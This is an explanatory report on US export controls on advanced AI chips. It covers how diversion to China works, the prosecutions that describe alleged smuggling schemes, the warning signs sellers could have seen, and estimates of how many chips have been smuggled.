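# AI chip smuggling and exporters' responsibility for diversion

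## What the export controls cover and how AI chips are sold

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to train and run AI models, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. They belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods with both civilian and military uses, and they cover both the chips and servers that contain them. A company needs a licence from BIS to send a controlled chip to China, and BIS applies a presumption of refusal to the most powerful chips. According to court cases and press reports, chips have still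 reached Chinese buyers through companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Taiwan and elsewhere.

The United States restricts AI chip exports to keep the chips out of weapons design, battlefield analysis and mass surveillance, the uses that BIS listed in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and to keep its lead in AI. Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls give up a large market to Huawei and other Chinese chip makers, and so speed up the growth of the industry that the United States wants to hold back.

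### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia designs its chips and contracts other companies to make them. For the H200, a data-centre model, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces the silicon and packages it with memory, and an assembler such as Foxconn mounts the finished processors on circuit boards. These manufacturers can tell which factory the chips go to next, but they have no commercial reason to know who will eventually use them.

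The boards go to a server maker, which builds the processors, commonly eight at a time, into servers with their own networking and cooling. The best-known American server makers are Supermicro, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Beyond this point, Nvidia often doesn't deal directly with the buyer. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, separates direct customers, which include server makers, distributors, cloud companies and AI developers, from indirect customers, which buy through them. Nvidia may well have spent months planning supply and layout with the cloud company behind a big order, but when a distributor sells a handful of servers from stock, Nvidia may know only the distributor. Even for its accounts, Nvidia has to estimate where the chips end up. It attributed 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers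 to end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves about a quarter for the rest of the world.

The server maker knows which company pays the invoice and the delivery address. If that company operates a data centre, the server maker may also install and service the machines, and so see them in place. If it is a distributor, a wholesaler that sells to smaller resellers, the server maker depends on the distributor for the name of the next buyer, and the distributor depends on the reseller for the name of the buyer after that. A cloud company, which keeps servers and rents out time on them over the internet, knows its tenants' accounts, but a tenant may be renting on behalf of somebody else. The end user is the party that will operate the chips, which in an ordinary rental is the cloud company, not the tenant.

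This chain has a few large buyers at the top and many more further down. In fiscal 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue and another for 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for a single quarter in November 2026, $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises outside the giant cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

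Any firm in the supply chain that sells or ships controlled chips across a border is an exporter and has some duty to look into its buyer. Often it has to rely mostly on the buyer's own account. A pass-through company exploits this by buying as the supposed end user and sending the goods on to someone else. The crudest version is a shell company, which has no real business. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, models the two smuggling routes it considers most likely. Smugglers either use shell companies to buy small lots from resellers, or set up a real cloud company as a front and buy larger lots directly from server builders or chip makers. The second route is harder for a seller to spot because the front company has premises and perhaps real customers.

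### Export, re-export, transfer and diversion

US jurisdiction applies to the item itself and continues through later sales. The terms below come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and this section uses a single server to illustrate them.

When a server maker in California ships a server to a customer in Singapore, that is an export, a shipment out of the United States. If the customer sells the server to a firm in Kuala Lumpur and sends it there, that is a re-export, a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. If the firm then hands the server to a different company across town, or keeps it but puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Each of these steps can need its own US licence, even if no American takes part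 in it.

Transshipment means shipping goods through an intermediate country on the way to another. According to a BIS (2012) booklet for exporters, the goods typically go from the ship into a bonded warehouse or free trade zone and never clear customs in the intermediate country. The practice is lawful and routine. For licensing, the destination that counts is the final one. In the booklet's example, a shipment from the United States to France through the United Kingdom is an export to France. By the same reasoning, a server that goes from California to Shanghai with a stop in Singapore is an export to China, whatever the paperwork for the first leg shows.

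Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a destination, user or use other than the authorised one. If the firm in Kuala Lumpur declared that it would run the server itself, sending it to Shenzhen would be diversion, and so would passing it to an unauthorised user in the next building. This is true even if the seller in California did not intend the diversion or know about it. BIS acknowledged in the same booklet that diversion can be inadvertent, and singled out transshipment hubs as risky because of the volume of goods and the number of intermediaries.

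Many Nvidia chips never enter the United States, but US export controls can still apply to them. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can fall under the EAR through the foreign direct product rules, which cover foreign-made goods produced with specified US technology or software, or in plants that are themselves products of it. Delivering that chip from Taiwan to Malaysia is then a re-export under US law, although to everyone involved it looks like an ordinary sale between two Asian companies.

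### The rules since 2022

BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). To get the figure one multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP and faster memory. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000.

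- October 2022: BIS required a licence to send China any chip that met two tests, a processing score of 4,800 or more and a high speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both. Nvidia then offered China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections.
- October 2023: In a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. From 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever those companies were. Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to fit under the new limits.
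- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
- April 2025: The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government reversed itself that summer. In July Nvidia announced that it had an assurance of licences, and in August BIS began to grant them, on the understanding that the Treasury would receive 15% of the revenue.
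- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory speed. The H200 falls under both limits and the B200 does not.
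- 31 May 2026: BIS published guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China.
- 19 November 2026: A new rule took effect on chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion, and formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Sales to companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports them.

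BIS (2026) announced the last rule as the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which was an unusual authorship. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. BIS could also put foreign parties on its Entity List. Exports to listed parties need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

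### Smuggling and what people confuse with it

Smuggling is deliberate diversion. The smuggler knows that a shipment needs a licence, does not have one, and gets the chips to the buyer by concealing the destination or the buyer's identity. Chinese companies can obtain American computing power in three other ways, and reports of Chinese firms "using Nvidia chips" often do not distinguish between them.

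The simplest legal explanation for an H200 in Shanghai is that BIS licensed its export. Under the January 2026 rule, an applicant has to certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for the product as a result and that shipments to China and Macau will stay at or below half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. In November Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre computing revenue from China for the following quarter. Licensed sales therefore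 explain few, if any, of the H200s found in China up to that February. This does not apply to older chips that China could buy freely before the controls.

Exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China since November 2023. In January 2025, BIS moved the part of this requirement that covered the most powerful chips into another section of the EAR, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, it announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, which left exporters unsure whether the older one still applied. Wise, Leonard and Young of the law firm Crowell & Moring trace these changes in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). BIS resolved the question for future sales in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing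 Items* (2026), where it confirmed that the requirement applied and had done so since 2023. In June, it added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that servers containing the chips were also covered.

There is no agreement about the year in between. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) described a potential loophole created by the Commerce Department itself, and reported that nobody could say how many chips had gone through it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, went further in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) and read the guidance as a sign that American firms had sold chips illicitly. The guidance doesn't support that conclusion, since BIS identified no specific sale and gave no count. If BIS is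 right that the requirement never lapsed, any unlicensed sale in that year broke the rules, but exporters can cite the agency's own announcement of May 2025 in their defence. BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice. The rules for new sales are clear but rather strange. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s delivered to Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chips.

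Chinese companies can use AI chips remotely without taking delivery of them. A company in Beijing might rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre that belongs to a Malaysian or American operator. For years the controls did not cover this. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). There were some limits, though. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training AI models that could support Chinese weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies had broken no export rule.

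The November 2026 rule changed this indirectly, by placing the licence requirement on the movement of the hardware, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that share workloads over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading a Chinese tenant across several linked sites. If an operator bought its chips for other customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese ones, that change of end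 use is an in-country transfer and needs its own licence.

The new requirement does not apply to rentals below the threshold, and Stan notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future supply. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. Operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 may therefore have to defend rentals they had good reason to think lawful.

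## How chips are diverted: what the criminal cases show

Criminal cases supply most of the public detail on how smugglers get AI chips to China, because prosecutors have to describe who ordered the hardware, what they told the seller and where the boxes went. Most of these details are still allegations. An indictment is a formal accusation that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecutors' side, and a complaint is filed without a grand jury's approval. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, but it does not prove the case against anyone else.

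By 8 December 2026 US prosecutors had charged at least 17 people in six cases. The main charge is usually conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Published tallies are lower because they leave cases out. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts eleven people in four cases since November 2025, and *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts fourteen defendants in five cases. The EconoTimes article also mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't identify the defendants involved.

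| US case | People charged | Alleged scale | Alleged route | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | 2 | At least 21 shipments | Singapore, Malaysia | Agents arrested both on a complaint |
| Janford Realtor (Florida) | 4 | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Agents arrested all four in November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas) | 3, and one company | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | Relabelled in a US warehouse, then sent abroad | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two men charged |
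| Supermicro servers (New York) | 4 | $2.5 billion sold to a pass-through company, at least $510 million of it diverted | Taiwan, then elsewhere in Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one man at large, one added in December 2026 |
| Thailand orders | 3 | 750 servers ordered, about $170 million | Thailand | Seller stopped the order; all three in custody in March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer (California) | 1 | More than $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Agents arrested the owner in October 2026 |

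Taiwan has brought a prosecution of its own, against nine people.

### False end users

In most of these cases, the main lie is about who will use the chips. The Florida defendants allegedly bought through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal despite its name. Dennis reports that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li ran the company and that it received $3.89 million by wire from China. Gerut (2025) reports in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* that the 400 A100s went from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents then stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. John Eisenberg, who heads the Justice Department's national security division, accused the group of falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts and misleading US authorities.

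Operation Gatekeeper is the most firmly established of these cases because the company at its centre has admitted its part. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling, and that the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Dennis reports that Hsu bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". According to EconoTimes, prosecutors also allege that a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods as SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. The local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. The $160 million reported for the scheme includes attempted as well as completed exports, so the value that reached China may be much lower.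 Two other businessmen face charges in the same operation, and the pleas do not establish their guilt.

Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, is a real reseller near Los Angeles that offers mostly Supermicro-based servers. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he bought controlled servers, submitted documents naming permissible end users and destinations, and sent the machines to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) puts their total value at more than $300 million, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* identifies the controlled parts as Nvidia's. An FBI official alleged that the Chinese government was the buyer.

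*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one Earthmade order in which Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Malaysia through Los Angeles. One of his alleged partners later told an official there that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. EconoTimes reports that the papers looked valid when the goods left, and prosecutors acknowledged that the declared destinations did not need a licence at the time. No licensing officer therefore had a reason to look at the order as long as the declaration was accepted. Under the November 2026 rule, the same shipment would normally need a licence.

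In the ALX Solutions case, the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint against two Chinese nationals, Yang and Geng, relies largely on export records, company records and websites. ALX was founded shortly after the Commerce Department began to require licences for the chips involved. It sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, companies that arrange transport for others and have no use for AI chips. The forwarders never paid for the goods. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid ALX instead, including a single Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024.

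### An order the seller stopped

Three other men allegedly tried to buy servers through Thailand and failed. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who ran a technology distributor in Georgia, approached a California server maker on behalf of a Thai company. He ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*. He also signed certifications that the equipment was not for China. Prosecutors say that English was working with Matthew Kelly, who ran a consulting and integration business in New York, and Stanley Yi Zheng, whose Hong Kong company supposedly sold fitness electronics. Prosecutors did not name the server maker, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies it as probably Supermicro, based on a model number on a purchase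 order, and the chip maker as probably Nvidia.

On 26 January 2024 the server maker replied to English with doubts about a $61.8 million order for 232 servers. The email thread included Zheng's company, which was based in China, but not the Thai company that was supposedly buying the servers. Staff at the chip maker were suspicious too. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the part-payment. In April English asked for 500 H100s for a different Thai company, with a new certificate naming that company as the end user.

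By then BIS had its own lead from an anonymous tipster, who had emailed the agency screenshots of messages between English, Zheng and others early in 2024. On 13 February 2026, officers at Newark airport stopped Kelly on his way back from Rome and held his phone and laptop. The phone contained a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", in which Zheng had told the others "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA". English had asked for a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on. That request could help either side at a trial, because it may mean that English wanted to stay within the law, or that he suspected something illegal and was willing to settle for a written assurance. All three men were in custody by 25 March 2026, on charges of conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls.

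Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its due diligence works well, and the checks did work on this order. But the buyers had made the problem easy to spot by copying a Hong Kong company into the emails. If CRN is right about the server maker, the company that rejected this order in early 2024 sold far more servers that year to a buyer with better paperwork.

### The pass-through company in the Supermicro case

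That buyer is a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The March 2026 indictment does not name the manufacturer, but two of the accused held senior posts at Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

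Prosecutors describe the route as follows. Brokers with customers in China worked with Liaw and Chang, who told executives at Company-1 what to order. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders through Supermicro's internal approval, the defendants and Company-1's executives produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user. By this account, two senior people at Supermicro deceived its compliance team.

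Company-1 bought $2.5 billion in servers, which news reports often describe as the amount diverted. Prosecutors have put a value only on the servers diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which they say were worth at least $510 million. They allege that much more went to China, in "massive quantities", but have not published a figure.

Supermicro's own auditors inspected the storage sites in August 2025. The defendants had allegedly filled the sites with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, which also reports an allegation that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. In December the Commerce Department arranged an inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer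 to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Prosecutors say Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the officials' questions. Replicas can pass a count and a serial-number check, but inspectors can detect them by trying to switch them on.

Reports that a Supermicro contractor was convicted in October 2026 refer to Sun's guilty plea; no jury has heard the case. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story based on a court filing, reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which is hard to reconcile with the filing. It adds that Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and that the court will sentence Sun on 8 September 2027.

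Sun's testimony could matter a great deal to the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese electronics executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They accuse him of diverting servers on behalf of customers that included Megaspeed, a large importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

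Supermicro is not a defendant. It dismissed Sun, cut ties with the other two original defendants, and has called their alleged conduct a breach of its policies and controls. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). That statement does not cover Liaw, who had left the board by then.

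### Insiders in the Taiwanese case

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people over an order for 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip than the B200. One of the nine worked for Nvidia and two for Supermicro. The case matters for judging sellers' diligence because the companies had rules that should have caught the order.

Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold these servers only to buyers on an approved list, who had to sign an agreement not to pass them on to prohibited parties such as customers in China. Orders of about eight or more servers also required a visit to the customer's site. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which draws on the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, reports that Flying Tiger Tech, a server trading firm, got onto the list. It declared that it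 was the end user of all 130 machines and would install them in Taiwan. The order went through Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, rather than directly to Supermicro.

Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. The other 56 never left Taiwan. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 of the 74 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan to handle those eight, and some allegedly built fake websites and falsified information to get around the controls.

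The prosecutors call an Nvidia manager, identified only by the surname Chang, the "key figure". This is a different person from the Supermicro manager in the New York case. They accuse Chang of authorising the release of the chips and want the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others. Supermicro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. Nvidia said it would help Taiwan resolve the allegations.

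If the charges are true, a stricter questionnaire for Flying Tiger would have made little difference, because some of the people whose job was to read the answers were part of the scheme. The New York indictment contains a similar allegation about Liaw and Chang. A seller can reduce this risk by giving the final check to staff who earn nothing from the sale. The Supermicro audit of August 2025 shows that even a separate compliance team can fail if the insiders and the customer prepare for its visit together.

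### What trade and purchase records add

Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so the cases are a poor sample of the smuggling trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used public records instead. For a study published in September 2026, its researchers searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registers for mentions of restricted Nvidia chips.

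They identified 50 shipments in the trade data that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server in the Thai and Earthmade orders. They look like the small-lot smuggling that CNAS modelled, not the bulk sales in the Supermicro case. Neither Vietnam nor India appears in the reported routes of the US prosecutions.

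C4ADS found in the Chinese records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were part of much larger contracts, each worth millions of dollars, and went through what C4ADS calls uncredentialed companies. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The records are good evidence of who ended up with the chips, which the US cases seldom establish, but weaker evidence of smuggling, because they don't show when the chips entered China. China could import A100s freely until late August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send them there, and people may still be reselling some of those older chips. C4ADS itself says that chips "likely" reach Chinese users by the routes it identified.

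C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade, and it is surely right. The purchase records cover about six months, and the researchers counted only chips named explicitly in a document. Such a search would have missed Hao Global's "adapter modules", as well as servers in unmarked boxes if the customs papers were equally vague. The $510 million that prosecutors allege for a few weeks of 2025 is 38 times the value of all 50 shipments. The study is therefore useful for finding routes and buyers, but its totals put no upper limit on the volume of diversion, which could be many times larger.

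### Warning signs and who could see them

Several of the buyers were unlikely users of AI chips. Hao Global had almost no assets, Janford Realtor was a property firm without property deals, and Zheng's company was in fitness electronics. Their suppliers or resellers could have learned most of this from a company search and a few questions about where the machines would run. A seller would have learned much less from a search on Earthmade, which really did sell servers. Flying Tiger also had a genuine business trading servers, but Albatron and Supermicro could both have asked why a trading firm was declaring itself the end user of 130 of them.

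Payments revealed some of the schemes. ALX shipped to companies that never paid it and was paid by companies to which it shipped nothing. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. In both cases the exporter is the accused party and had no wish to notice, which leaves detection to the banks. A bank may not know which chips need a licence, but it can see a small computer reseller receiving more than $100 million from shipping companies.

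Delivery to a freight forwarder is harder to judge, since forwarders handle a large share of ordinary trade. It becomes suspicious when the paperwork lists the forwarder as the final recipient, as in the ALX shipments. BIS and customs officials can find that pattern in export filings, and agents used export records to build the ALX case. The people who handled the goods saw more. Workers at the warehouse in the Gatekeeper case allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the logistics company in the Supermicro case moved expensive servers into plain boxes. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for either, although a warehouse worker may not know that the goods are under export control.

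Company-1's storage of its servers stands out as a warning sign. AI servers lose value quickly, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them normally wants them running. Supermicro's auditors found about two thousand apparent servers in storage, and prosecutors' descriptions of the audit mention only that the auditors counted them. Delays in building a data centre can leave servers in storage, so the auditors did not have proof of diversion. But they could have asked for the data centre's address and the date its power would be connected, and Supermicro could have held back further orders until it had checked the answers.

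Nvidia knew more about some of these sales than others. In the Thai case, Nvidia vetted the order and its staff objected. In the Taiwan case, prosecutors say an Nvidia manager approved the release of the chips. Hao Global bought from a supplier in North Carolina, and Nvidia may have had no record of the sale beyond the supplier's name.

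## How many chips have reached China

There is no official count of the AI chips smuggled into China, so researchers estimate the total from partial evidence. One method adds up the known cases and divides by the share of all smuggling they probably represent. If the known cases are a quarter of the trade, the total is four times as large. The other method multiplies the number of dealers selling the chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both methods rely on at least one number that nobody has measured.

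The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), uses both. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the world's AI computing power. The paper's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. An A100 is about a third of an H100-equivalent, and a B200 is more than two. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

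### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI began with a list of twelve alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involves a college student and six A100s. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents: Supermicro, with about 141,000, and Megaspeed, with 111,000. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than it had in its data centres.

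Most of the study's entries are allegations. It ties only one, Hao Global's 1,776 H100s, to a plea agreement. The rest come from criminal charges and journalists' investigations, which include interviews with brokers who gave only a first name. Since April, Sun's guilty plea has strengthened the Supermicro entry, but it does not establish how many of the servers reached China.

Epoch AI therefore reduced the figures by assuming that about 80% of what prosecutors and reporters allege is accurate, with a range of 61% to 94%, and by setting separate ranges for the biggest cases. The Supermicro indictment alleges that most of what Company-1 ordered went to China, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, the range is zero to 50,000 chips, because a chip missing from a data centre is not necessarily in China. Epoch AI left attempts that are known to have failed,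 such as the Thai order, off the list.

The study also estimates the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that investigators or journalists have found. Its median estimate is 25%, based partly on detection rates for other crimes (25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud). Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because once investigators catch a repeat offender they can trace the earlier shipments too. That is plausible, but it does not establish whether the right number is 15% or 50%. The study gives a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote, without explaining the difference.

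A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this rate:

total = alleged amount × share that is real and arrived ÷ detection rate

At the midpoint of each range, three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is about 106,000 H100-equivalents and half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000. The other ten cases add 30,000, bringing the total to about 191,000. If 80% of that is accurate, about 153,000 remain. The estimate of all chips smuggled then depends on what share of smuggling is detected.

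| Assumed detection rate | Known amount, after discounts | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 153,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 153,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 153,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 153,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI ran the full calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating it many times with random values for every uncertain input. For this half of the study, the median was about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone produces nearly all of that interval.

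Using a single detection rate also assumes that all smuggling is equally visible, which is doubtful. A $2.5 billion server order attracts auditors, officials and reporters, while a dealer with a few dozen chips may go unnoticed. A 25% rate implies about 460,000 unreported H100-equivalents, more than five times the discounted Supermicro figure. These may have come from several more schemes of that size or from a very large number of small ones. But if investigators have already found most of the giant schemes, multiplying the chips from those schemes by four overstates the total.

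However, cases can take years to surface. The study's list omits the Earthmade case because the charges, which concern sales in 2023 and 2024, came six months after the study appeared. At the price of Earthmade's order for 27 servers, $300 million buys roughly 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips at eight per server. If the charges are true, Earthmade would be the fourth-largest entry on the list. One case cannot establish the detection rate, but it suggests that the list was incomplete.

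### Counting the dealers

Selling chips under US export control is not illegal within China, so dealers there advertise and some talk to journalists. Epoch AI draws on a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors and an August 2024 *New York Times* article that found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

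Based on reports like these, Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors operated in 2024 and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Both ranges come from CNAS. Their geometric midpoints are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which multiply to 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and that end users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 145,000. The full model allows for a few very large vendors, which pull average sales well above those of the typical vendor.

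For 2025, the estimated number of vendors has a wider range, 20 to 200, because journalists published fewer counts that year. The study also allows for much bigger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20. The *Financial Times* estimated that more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips changed hands in China over three months in that period, almost $400 million of it through a company called Gate of the Era. Such sums are hard to compare with those in indictments because they can be based on different prices. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion, at street prices, into about 24,000 chips, or $42,000 each. The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, at the manufacturer's prices, works out at about $31,000 a chip for a similar mix of models.

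This method's weakness is that it relies on what dealers say about their own business. The count would be too high if a broker advertised stock he only hoped to find, or if two brokers offered the same servers.

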